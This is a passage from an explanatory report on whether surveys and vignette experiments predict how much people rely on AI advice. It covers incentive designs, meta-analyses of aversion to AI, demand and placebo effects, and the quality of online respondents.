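With a 10-cent reward, no penalty and an effort cost of 1 cent, the last term is 0.10, so this person will accept answers from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. A $1 reward shrinks that margin to one point. Adding a 10-cent penalty to the 10-cent reward, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, halves the margin from ten points to five. A tiny bonus can produce over-reliance that larger stakes would reduce, even among people who know exactly how accurate the AI is.

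Holstein and colleagues tested what happens when the payment rule also rewards independent work. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. Three groups had different payment rules, all with a maximum bonus of £1.80.

| Payment per image | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
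|---|---|---|---|
| £0.06 if correct | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| £0.03 if correct, plus £0.03 if solved alone | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| £0.03 if correct, plus £0.06 if solved alone when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

The payment rule greatly changed measured reliance but barely affected accuracy. Some participants only appeared to work independently, admitting that they chose "solve" just to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. Others who gave the AI's answer may have solved the image honestly, so the third column may overstate how often participants gamed the rule.

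These results make it hard to say what a vignette study should predict. If a survey had found that half of people would accept the AI's answers, it would have closely matched one group and overestimated reliance in another by 37 points, even though both groups did the same task with the same AI.

Workplaces also have payment rules, but money for correct answers is only part of them. The next table returns to the participant who is 60 percent accurate with a 70 percent accurate AI, ignoring effort. It adds invented penalties for blame and an invented benefit for pride, in cents so they can be compared with the bonus.

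| What the person faces besides 10 cents per correct answer | Value of copying the AI | Value of deciding alone | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else, as in the study | 7 | 6 | Copy |
| Blame of 20 for an error copied from the AI, 10 for one's own error | 1 | 2 | Decide alone |
| Blame of 10 for an error copied from the AI, 20 for one's own error | 4 | −2 | Copy |
| No blame, but pride worth 2 in deciding for oneself | 7 | 8 | Decide alone |

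The AI's accuracy is the same in every row, and so is the person's. A professional who must justify every decision might behave as in the second row, and a clerk whose manager questions every override might behave as in the third. An experiment whose only incentive is a bonus puts everyone in the first row. It may therefore find much more reliance than the professional's workplace would produce, and miss how strongly the clerk's workplace pushes people to accept the AI's answers.

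### What a bonus cannot supply

Paying people for good decisions solves some problems with hypothetical questions. It gives them a reason to concentrate, and they can expect to earn less if they choose a source they know is worse.

Payment does not correct people's beliefs about the AI. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) paid participants for accurate stock price forecasts and let them buy advice from an algorithm, financial experts or students. Participants stated the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. They bought the advice at that price if it was no higher than their limit. People do best under this method by stating their true valuation, and economists use it to avoid hypothetical bias.

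Participants offered the most for the algorithm's advice, although it was the least accurate of the three sources in the first experiment. The advice cost them more than it earned them, and participants in a second experiment kept overpaying even after frequent, detailed feedback. Their stated valuations were probably sincere but were poor guides to what the advice was worth. A survey could predict such purchases well because respondents may share the buyers' mistaken belief.

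Money can also displace the motives that researchers want to study. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on human-AI decisions, all using online crowd workers, and warn that payment can become participants' main motive, rather than the stakes of the decision. For example, someone playing a judge may try to be accurate to earn a bonus, not for the reasons a judge would have. They also found that researchers usually set the amounts without explaining how, though by Holstein's formula the amount affects how much reliance researchers should expect.

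Accountability is probably the most important missing motive. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance on automated aids. They compare their own bonus to that accountability, but say nobody knows whether larger or reputational stakes would reduce deference to AI further.

A vignette can at least describe accountability, such as liability for errors or a demanding supervisor. Filiz and colleagues found that such descriptions can change people's choices, but their results don't show that real consequences would change them in the same way. A hospital that plans to change its rule about who is responsible for errors could test this by asking its doctors how they would respond under the old and new rules, then comparing their answers with override records from before and after the change.

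## Do meta-analyses find less aversion to AI in more realistic studies?

Meta-analyses disagree on this question. One concludes that aversion to AI shrinks as studies become more realistic, while another finds that people respond less favorably to AI when researchers measure behavior instead of attitudes. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as behavior and which other study features it controlled for.

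A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the studies use different scales, researchers first convert each result into a common unit, the effect size. A moderator is a feature that varies between studies, such as whether participants earned money for accuracy, and might explain why some effects are larger than others. To test a moderator, researchers compare the average effect in studies with the feature to the average in studies without it.

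The usual effect size in this literature is Cohen's *d*, which is negative when people respond less favorably to an AI than to a human:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean response to the AI} - \text{mean response to the human}}{\text{standard deviation of the responses}}$$

### How large the average aversion is

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average *d* of −0.21 (95% CI −0.29 to −0.14).

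This is a small difference. Suppose one group rates an AI adviser and another rates a human adviser on a seven-point scale, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The AI's average rating would be about 0.3 points lower. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who rated the AI would give the higher rating about 44 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no aversion. If half of people would accept the human's advice, about 42 percent would accept the AI's.

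Individual results vary widely around this average. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, an analysis page in the team's online repository, the 440 effects range from −2.43 to 1.66. The true effect in a new, comparable study would probably lie between −1.20 and 0.78. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with this spread, about a third of them favor the AI.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants and attributes much of this variation to the task. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personalization (taking account of someone's individual circumstances). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). *Why our minds sometimes say no* (MIT Sloan, 2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI is more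 accurate, because they want the doctor to understand their particular case.

The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. Given Qin's two figures, the average would be zero if 65 percent of the effects came from the tasks that favor AI.

### One realistic feature at a time

Zehnle and colleagues report in their abstract that effects shrink with greater ecological validity. They present this on the front page of their repository, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository* (2025), as their answer to how much of the resistance to AI is an artifact of research methods.

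The repository also contains separate estimates for five study features related to realism. In the table, a positive difference means less aversion in the more realistic studies. The intervals are approximate because they are based on rounded standard errors.

| More realistic feature | Effects with it | Average *d* with it | Average *d* without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
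| Incentive-compatible | 52 (12%) | −0.16 | −0.22 | +0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29) |
| Behavioral outcome | 67 (15%) | −0.14 | −0.23 | +0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25) |
| Field setting | 21 (5%) | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.04 (−0.32 to 0.24) |
| More than text to look at | 43 (10%) | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24) |
| Sample not recruited online | 184 (42%) | −0.16 | −0.26 | +0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |

Three of the five differences point toward less aversion and two toward more, but none is statistically significant. Several features together may show a trend that no single one does, but these estimates alone don't establish that realism reduces aversion.

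The meta-analyses don't rule out less aversion in realistic studies either, because few such studies exist. The interval for field settings includes both no aversion and more than twice the aversion found in the laboratory. If measuring behavior reduces aversion by 0.09, researchers would need roughly six times as much evidence to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Other features made a clearer difference:

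- People were averse to AI when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27) but not when it was a non-expert (0.01).
- They were averse to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) but hardly to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05).
- Aversion was twice as large when the same participants judged both the AI and the human (−0.38) as when different participants did (−0.19).

These results fit the explanations earlier experiments suggested for why stated preferences and advice-taking differ. They also suggest that leaving the human's expertise vague in a vignette can change the result more than not offering a bonus.

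### What counts as behavior

Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger for attitudes than for behavior. Zehnle and colleagues' behavioral estimate points in the opposite direction, but it is too imprecise to contradict that finding.

One possible explanation is that behavior differs less between AI and humans than attitudes do, whichever of the two people prefer. If every effect on behavior were half as large as the corresponding effect on attitudes, Qin's 0.27 in tasks where people prefer AI would shrink to about 0.14, which looks like less appreciation. In tasks where people prefer humans, −0.50 would shrink to −0.25, which looks like less aversion. Zehnle's pool shows aversion on average, so the same shrinkage would appear there as a move toward AI. Qin's result could then reflect tasks where people prefer AI, and Zehnle's an average dominated by tasks where they prefer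 humans.

The meta-analyses may also disagree because they group outcomes differently. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects to study how acceptance of AI depends on whether people see it as a tool or as an agent that acts for itself. Their "behavioral acceptance" category covers 160 of these effects and combines actual use with the intention to use AI. They coded only seven of the 287 effects as coming from a real-world setting, so at least 153 of the 160 behavioral effects come from settings they classed as hypothetical.

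*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) reports intentions and behavior separately, drawing on 943 effects on customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers' intentions were much less favorable toward algorithms than toward humans (*d* of about −0.51), but their behavior was nearly the same toward both (about −0.06). Both values were converted from correlations to *d* for this report.

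Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be skeptical of automated agents but eventually choose them or buy from them as if they were human. That is a little too strong for the evidence on algorithms, since the interval for behavior runs from about −0.25 to 0.13, which includes an aversion as large as Zehnle's average. Also, some studies measured intentions and others measured behavior, so the gap doesn't show that the same customers acted against their stated intentions.

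Combining intentions with behavior can make people's behavior look averse. Gelbrich and colleagues had 211 effects on intentions and 92 on behavior. With every effect counted equally, the average is about −0.04 for behavior alone but about −0.21 for both together. Zehnle's data show a similar pattern. The strict category for behavioral outcomes averages −0.14, while a broader "behavioral" category, which probably includes intentions, has about twice as many effects and averages −0.22.

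| Meta-analysis | What the behavioral group contains | Response to AI in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | Behavioral outcomes, strictly coded (15% of effects) | Slightly less averse than elsewhere, perhaps by chance |
| Qin and colleagues | Behavioral as opposed to attitudinal outcomes | Less appreciation than for attitudes |
| Li and colleagues | Use and intended use (56%) | About as averse as for attitudes, or more so with other features held constant |
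| Gelbrich and colleagues | Behavior without intentions (10%) | Close to no aversion |

Jiang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter?*, supports Gelbrich's pattern. It combined 170 studies of frontline marketing and services and found that AI reliably improved behavioral outcomes, while its effects on attitudes were more fragile.

Gelbrich's separation of intentions from behavior is the most relevant for forecasting reliance from vignettes, because a vignette usually measures an intention. The results suggest that vignettes overstate how much customers will avoid an AI that replaces an employee.

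### One feature at a time or all together

Li and colleagues also show that a moderator's estimated effect can change a lot when the model includes other moderators. When they compared outcome types alone, average acceptance was −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behavior, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in a model with 22 features, behavioral outcomes were 0.27 less favorable to AI than attitudes (interval −0.41 to −0.13). In the same model, responses were 0.36 more favorable with incentives (0.16 to 0.56).

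These two effects can cancel out if researchers tend to offer bonuses when they measure behavior. The difference between behavior and attitudes without any adjustment is then approximately

$$\text{unadjusted difference} = b_{\text{behavior}} + b_{\text{bonus}} \times (p_{\text{behavior}} - p_{\text{attitude}})$$

where *p* is the share of each group's effects that come from incentivized studies. There were 72 incentivized effects in all. If every one of them was a behavioral outcome, *p* would be 45 percent for behavior and zero for attitudes, and the formula gives −0.27 + 0.36 × 0.45, or about −0.10. That is much closer to the unadjusted difference of −0.05, and the model's other features could account for the rest.

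If the model is right, two ways of making a study more realistic have opposite effects. Replacing an unpaid rating with an unpaid choice would make people look more averse to AI, and adding a bonus would more than reverse this. The net change from an unpaid rating to an incentivized choice would be about +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

The real-world setting itself made no detectable difference in Li's model. But only seven effects came from real-world settings, and the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.34, so this result is almost uninformative.

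### What moderators cannot show

Researchers usually assign participants to the AI or the human at random within each experiment, but whether an experiment is realistic or hypothetical is not random. Realistic studies may therefore also differ from hypothetical ones in their topics, years and types of AI.

The difference between behavioral and other outcomes could come entirely from the choice of human alternative. About 81 percent of the effects in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis compare the AI with an expert. Suppose that share is 50 percent for behavioral outcomes and 86 percent for the rest, which is consistent with the total. The averages of −0.27 for experts and 0.01 for non-experts would then give −0.13 for behavioral outcomes and −0.23 for the others. These are almost exactly the averages that Zehnle and colleagues found, even though measuring behavior has no effect in this example.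 The split is invented but plausible, because many advice-taking experiments compare an algorithm with other participants.

Time is another confounder. Average aversion in Zehnle's data was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for the most recent period. If recent studies also tend to be more realistic, realistic studies will show less aversion, possibly for reasons unrelated to realism. Li's joint model adjusts for publication year, but it can't adjust for the differences between studies that coders inevitably miss. Zehnle's newest effects also date from 2023, so few of the effects in that data can reflect experience with today's AI systems.

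Selective publication could also make realism appear to reduce aversion even if it doesn't. A researcher can run a vignette study in a day and drop it if the result is dull, but someone who has spent a year on a field experiment will probably publish it whatever it shows. Published vignette studies would then exaggerate aversion more than published field experiments do.

The evidence on publication bias is mixed. Li and colleagues included only work from well-ranked journals and conferences, and their tests suggested minimal bias. Gelbrich and colleagues searched for unpublished work and found little sign of bias. But the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that, for tasks where people see AI as less capable and want personalization, published effects showed more aversion than unpublished ones by 0.83, about four times Zehnle's average. For tasks where people see AI as more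 capable but still want personalization, published effects were more favorable to AI by almost the same amount.

Agreement between meta-analyses is also weaker evidence than it seems. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 468 effects and again found that customers respond less favorably to AI on average. But these meta-analyses cover much of the same literature, so many of the same experiments probably appear in several of them.

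Experiments that randomly assign people to different payments or response formats within a single study avoid confounding these features with others. They are therefore better evidence about the effects of payment and response format than any moderator analysis, although each covers only one or two tasks.

A more basic limitation is that these meta-analyses compare responses to AI with responses to humans and do not measure reliance. In several articles on Qin's list, participants such as job applicants reacting to automated interviews and readers judging machine-written news would never operate the system, which is also true of many vignette readers. Gelbrich and colleagues excluded studies in which the AI supported an employee instead of replacing one, so their near-zero result for behavior does not cover a doctor or loan officer using a decision aid. People could also treat an AI exactly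 as they treat a human adviser, giving a *d* of zero, and still accept most of its mistakes.

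## Do participants answer as they think the researchers want?

Participants in online surveys mostly do not answer as they think the researchers want. Even when researchers tell them the hypothesis, their answers usually change little or not at all. A related and more serious problem for research on AI is that people often expect a system to help them because it is called AI, even when it does nothing. Vignette studies are especially prone to this problem because participants answer before they have used the system.

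### How a demand effect arises

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that participants treat an experiment partly as a problem to solve, trying to work out its purpose and then responding in a way that supports the hypothesis. Orne called the cues they use "demand characteristics", which can include rumors, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. A demand effect is a change in responses caused by participants' guesses about what the researchers expect.

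Suppose a vignette study compares a medical AI that explains its advice with one that doesn't. A demand effect requires four things of a participant. They have to notice a cue, such as a suspiciously long passage about explanations. They have to guess that the researchers expect explanations to raise trust, which is harder if they see only one version of the text. They have to want to help the researchers, and they have to be able to change their answer easily.

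Orne's evidence mostly concerns the third step. In informal pilot experiments, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participants did. Participants kept going for hours even when the instructions told them to tear up each finished sheet, and they later explained the task as something like an endurance test. But the groups had only three or four people each, and doing a dull task differs from giving a false answer. People who fill in online forms for pay also have no experimenter in the room to please.

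The last step explains why trust ratings should be more vulnerable than costly choices. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, model a participant who chooses a response *a* to maximize

$$U(a) = v(a) + \varphi\,E[h]\,a$$

Here *v*(*a*) is the value to the participant of giving response *a*, apart from any wish to please the researchers, and *φ* is the strength of that wish. *E*[*h*] is the participant's belief about what the researchers want, from −1 (certain that they want a low response) to 1 (certain that they want a high one).

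For a simple illustration, suppose that moving away from one's sincere response *a*₀ costs *k*/2 times the squared distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = a_0 + \frac{\varphi\,E[h]}{k}$$

If *φ* is 0.2 and the participant is certain that the researchers want high ratings, the rating moves by half a point when *k* is 0.4 and by a tenth of a point when *k* is 2. Changing a trust rating from 5 to 6 is only slightly dishonest and loses the participant no money, so its *k* is small. Choosing the worse of two advisers has a larger *k* when a bonus depends on the choice, because the participant could lose money.

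### How to bound a demand effect

Random assignment does not protect a study from demand effects, because the wording that differs between the groups may itself be the cue. The difference that researchers observe is

$$\text{observed effect} = \text{true effect} + \text{demand effect in group 1} - \text{demand effect in group 2}$$

If participants' guesses about what the researchers want raise both groups' answers equally, the effect cancels out when the groups are compared, as a uniform hypothetical bias does, but if those guesses push the groups in opposite directions, they can create a difference where none exists.

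Researchers cannot observe the demand effect directly, so de Quidt and colleagues tell some participants that they expect higher responses than normal and others that they expect lower ones. If these explicit cues are at least as informative as the cues already in the study, the two sets of answers should lie on either side of the answer people would give without any demand.

In an invented example, two versions of a vignette get mean trust ratings of 5.0 and 4.6, and explicit cues about what the researchers want can move each mean by 0.15 in either direction.

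| | Researchers say they expect less trust | No cue | Researchers say they expect more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that explains its advice | 4.85 | 5.00 | 5.15 |
| AI that does not | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 |

The smallest plausible effect of explanations is the low mean in the first row minus the high mean in the second, 4.85 − 4.75 = 0.1. The largest is 5.15 − 4.45 = 0.7. The true effect therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so demand alone cannot explain the observed difference of 0.4. If the cues had moved each mean by 0.25, the range would have been −0.1 to 0.9, and demand could have explained the whole difference.

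De Quidt and colleagues gave about 19,000 online participants cues about how the researchers wanted them to respond in 11 economics tasks, mostly games about dividing or investing money. Weak cues stated what the researchers expected, while strong cues told participants that they would "do us a favor" by responding higher or lower. On average, the gap between participants cued to respond higher and those cued to respond lower was 0.13 standard deviations with weak cues and 0.6 with strong ones.

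For trust ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these gaps would be about 0.2 points for weak cues and 0.9 points for strong ones. The 0.4-point effect in the example would stay positive with weak cues (0.2 to 0.6) but could disappear or reverse with strong ones (−0.5 to 1.3). De Quidt and colleagues consider the weak bounds sufficient for most studies, since researchers rarely announce what they expect. That is reasonable, but the averages from these games may not apply to ratings of AI.

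The method also depends on participants not doing the opposite of what researchers ask, and too few do so to matter much. In a version where the same people responded with and without a strong cue, about 65 percent changed their answers in the requested direction, 30 percent did not change them and 5 percent changed them the other way.

In AI vignettes, participants may take a sentence such as "we expect people to trust this system more" as information about how good the system is. The sentence could then change their sincere opinions as well as what they report, and the bounds would no longer measure demand effects alone.

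The same experiments give mixed support to the idea that participants follow the researchers' wishes less when money is at stake. In a task where people repeatedly pressed two keys, strong cues about what the researchers wanted changed effort about 3.5 times as much when effort was unpaid as when it earned one cent per 100 points. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that participants valued pleasing the researchers about as much as a 20 percent increase in that pay. But in tasks run with both hypothetical and real money, cues changed both kinds of choice about equally. They suggest that the stakes may have been too low. A small bonus in an AI experiment may therefore do little to stop participants from answering as they think the researchers want.

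### What happens when researchers reveal the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science designs in five surveys with more than 12,000 participants. Several of the designs were vignettes. One described a welfare recipient as either unlucky or lazy, and another described a country developing nuclear weapons as either a democracy or not.

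In some of the experiments, randomly chosen participants first read the hypothesis. This raised the share who could later pick it from a list by 14 percentage points in one early experiment and 19 in another, but it did not make the results more favorable to the hypothesis. In two experiments, some participants instead read that the researchers expected the opposite result, and their answers didn't follow that prediction either.

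Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 points and the effect of describing the welfare recipient as lazy by about five. In two samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus made no detectable difference. This may be partly because many respondents did not take in the hypothesis, which keeps them from answering to please the researchers but is a problem in itself.

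Participants could also have guessed the hypothesis themselves, which would have inflated the results even in the group that received no information about it. Mummolo and Peterson compared people who had guessed the first experiment's hypothesis with those who had not. In the next experiment, the effect was about six points larger among those who had guessed correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. They made up 38 percent of the sample, so even if the whole difference came from participants answering as they thought the researchers wanted, it would have inflated the average effect by only two or three points. That would matter little for an effect of 18 points, but more for the 4.3-point preference for human over algorithmic loan decisions in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*.

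More recent experiments had similar results. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. One experiment used a game about sharing money, one used a vignette about a moral dilemma, and one used an intervention to change attitudes toward a group. Telling participants about the hypothesis changed what they thought was being tested, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed behavior, judgments or attitudes. The vignette experiment is the most relevant here, although it concerned a moral dilemma rather than trust.

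The wider literature is less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies. Explicit cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about the size of the average aversion to AI in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis. The effect in a new study could plausibly range from −0.46 to 0.89. If true effects follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, explicit cues would move responses away from the hypothesis in about a quarter of cases.

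Orne suggested that such reversals may happen because participants want a study to work but also want to be honest. He suspected that cues have the most influence when they convey the study's purpose without making it obvious, and that participants who become fully aware of the purpose may overcorrect in trying to be honest. Mummolo and Peterson found weak evidence of this in an experiment about choosing news articles. Participants who read the hypothesis were slightly less likely to confirm it, but this result did not appear in a second version of the experiment.

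If Orne is right, announcing a hypothesis is a poor way to test the effect of the subtler cues in an ordinary vignette. The bounds could also be too narrow. But in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments the most obvious cues had the largest effects, so participants don't always compensate.

### Expecting a capable AI

Studies in which people use computers give more reason for concern. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (Iarygina et al., 2024), participants who were led to believe that they were evaluating a research-based keyboard performed better at text entry and reported a better experience. In a second study, participants imagined a virtual reality experiment in which people can come to feel that a virtual body is their own. They gave the answers that the hypothesis predicted even when they did not experience the illusion. Participants in a vignette study also imagine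 a situation, and they too can work out what someone in it is supposed to feel.

The keyboard result may have less to do with pleasing researchers than with a placebo effect. Patients can benefit from a sham treatment because they expect it to help. Researchers have looked for the same effect with sham AI, a system that participants believe uses AI although it does nothing.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) report two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles with supposed help from an adaptive AI. The help did not exist, but believing in it made participants expect to perform better. Afterwards they still thought they had done better, although their actual performance was no different.

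In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tried to lower participants' expectations of AI. They told some of their 64 laboratory participants that an AI system was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance, and told others that it had improved performance. Participants then identified briefly displayed letters, both with the sham AI supposedly active and with it supposedly inactive.

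Participants were optimistic about the AI even when given the negative description. Across both groups, they estimated that they would get, or had got, about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. They did respond slightly faster with it, in 604 milliseconds instead of 611, and were right 90.1 percent of the time instead of 89.4. These improvements are tiny, since practice alone made people about 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

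In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, and some had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those participants were less optimistic and no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to perform better overall with it. A vignette that describes an AI's weaknesses may therefore have less influence than its author intends, partly because readers don't absorb it and partly because they keep their prior expectations.

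People's expectations of an AI do not always affect what happens when they use it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They believed that a predictive AI was assisting them in one condition and that an AI was using signals from a body sensor in another.

| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with body sensor" |
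|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Usability rating after use (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |

Expectations rose by about two points, but performance and ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably between conditions. In interviews, most participants still said they noticed some support, often describing the mouse with predictive AI as smoother or faster.

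The study was too small to rule out modest effects on use. The increase in expectations may also be partly a demand effect. Each student knew that the experiment compared an ordinary mouse with two AI versions and had to predict how they would do with each "compared to the other configurations". Students could easily have guessed which answer the researchers expected.

These findings are compatible with the null results from online surveys. Participants who know the hypothesis have a reason to change their answers only if they want the researchers to be right. Believing that a system contains a capable AI gives participants a reason to expect help from it, whatever they think of the researchers, so their high ratings may be sincere. The two effects are not always clearly distinct, and *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* offers a framework for cases in which demand characteristics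 change what people experience.

The distinction also affects how to fix a study, because hiding the hypothesis does not remove participants' expectations of AI. To separate the benefits of a new system from the benefits of its label, researchers can give a control group a sham version with the same description.

Forecasts should sometimes include the effect of participants' expectations. A company that sells an "AI mouse" will raise its customers' expectations just as a vignette does, so the vignette might correctly predict their interest in buying one. It is less useful for predicting what they will think or do after using the mouse. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people perceived it but not how they used its advice.

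### Whether participants believe in the AI

Many laboratory studies of reliance also use an AI that does not exist. Collins (2025) describes an experiment on low-carbohydrate meals in a draft blog post, *The AI that wasn't*. Buçinca and colleagues, who ran the experiment, wrote the AI's answers themselves to control its errors. In another experiment, Rastogi and colleagues used a real model but told participants that it was 85 percent accurate, when its accuracy on the test data was 66.5 percent. They chose 15 practice cases of which the model got about 85 percent right, so participants had no way to notice.

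Experimental economists largely ban this kind of deception, partly because suspicious participants behave differently and partly because people who discover that one experiment deceived them may distrust the next. The problem is old. A student told Orne that "Psychologists always lie!" Distrust would also undermine the bounding method, because participants who expect deception may ignore a statement of what the researchers want.

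Collins suspects that many participants in the past decade's experiments did not believe the AI was real, and that even fewer believed in the supposed human adviser. The available checks gave mixed results. None of von Felten's 28 students suspected deception, even when the interviewer asked about it. Of Kloft's 64 participants, 27 fully believed in the AI, 27 partly believed and 10 did not.

Neither check is conclusive. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide their suspicions because admitting them might spoil their data, and researchers don't press them. Von Felten's interviews could therefore overstate belief. Kloft and colleagues asked only after revealing the truth, so some participants may have said they had suspected it all along even if they hadn't.

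Doubt that the advice comes from an AI could distort measured reliance in either direction. Participants who think the researchers wrote the advice might follow it because the researchers know the right answers, or reject it as a trap. Generative AI makes this problem easier to avoid because researchers can use a real model, as Marcoccia and colleagues did in their film experiments.

Vignettes don't require this deception, because readers can know that the situation is invented. But readers then have to imagine the AI, and two people who give the same rating may be imagining very different systems.

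### Whether asking about trust changes reliance

A questionnaire can also change what people do later, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. Someone who has just rated their trust in an AI as 6 out of 7 might follow its next recommendation to be consistent with that rating. If so, studies that ask about trust before measuring reliance would overstate how well trust ratings predict it.

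Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested this in an experiment where 149 people judged patterns in geometric figures with an AI's help. The researchers varied whether participants answered the trust questionnaire before the first or the second block of the task, and whether the questionnaire was short or long. Neither affected how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations or how long they took.

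Each comparison had about 75 people per side, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, and it could have missed a smaller effect. Asking about trust before every case might also influence reliance more than a single questionnaire does. But the result gives no reason to think that asking about trust once substantially changes later reliance.

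Correlations between trust and reliance were notably low, even though both were measured in the same session. Reliance matched the AI accuracy stated in the instructions. Participants may have been using this information sensibly, but they can also infer from a stated accuracy how often the researchers expect them to agree with the AI.

### Wanting to look good

Demand effects differ from social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good whether or not they support the hypothesis. If researchers expect doctors to accept an AI's output without checking it, a doctor who wants to help the researchers would admit to skipping checks, while one who wants to appear conscientious would claim to check everything. Hiding the hypothesis would remove only the demand effects.

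People can also change their behavior simply because someone is watching, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. De Quidt and colleagues compared five experiments in which one person decided how much money to give another. Four varied how anonymous the giver was, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. These conditions changed giving by about 21 percent on average, slightly more than the 17 percent gap that weak demand cues produced in the same kind of game. Givers may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, trying to look generous, or both.

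For questions about oversight, social desirability is probably the larger problem. Few respondents can guess a researcher's hypothesis about automation, but every doctor or loan officer knows they are supposed to check a machine's work. Researchers cannot easily correct for this bias by identifying the respondents most concerned with their image. That approach did not help in Forster and Neugebauer's hiring study.

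## Do online participants stand in for the people who will use the system?

Online participants represent the public fairly well when researchers compare two versions of a vignette. They are less useful for predicting how many people would rely on a system or who those people would be, and especially for predicting what trained professionals would do with it. Some participants answer carelessly or have a chatbot answer for them. Even careful participants differ from many eventual users, and those who answered in 2019 had never used a modern chatbot.

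### Careless answers

Many vignette studies use opt-in samples, made up of people who sign up to take surveys, usually for money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, describes a Pew Research Center survey that asked 11,114 such people in the United States four questions about things that almost nobody has done. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, 6 percent said they used an invented social network, and 18 percent gave at least one false answer of this kind.

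Bogus respondents tend to say yes whatever the question. In Mercer's survey, 7 percent answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. If 5 percent of people would really let an AI choose their medication, but 7 percent of a sample says yes to everything, the survey will show about 12 percent (0.93 × 5 + 7). If the true figure were 80 percent, the survey would show about 81. These respondents therefore distort estimates of reliance most when few people would rely on the system.

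Bogus respondents can also create false differences between groups. They often claim to be young, and 10 percent of those who gave an age between 18 and 29 said yes to at least 10 questions. If the true figure for this group were also 5 percent, and that 10 percent always said yes, the survey would show 14.5 percent. So a survey could show that young people are more willing to rely on AI when they are not.

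Participants who click without reading do less damage to comparisons between versions of a vignette, because they respond the same way to every version. They shrink the measured effect without reversing it, and blanket acceptance did the same in the Swiss citizenship survey.

The share of participants who answer carelessly depends heavily on the platform. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that people recruited through Prolific or CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read than people from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Qualtrics or an undergraduate pool. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found that companies with their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces that combine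 many sources.

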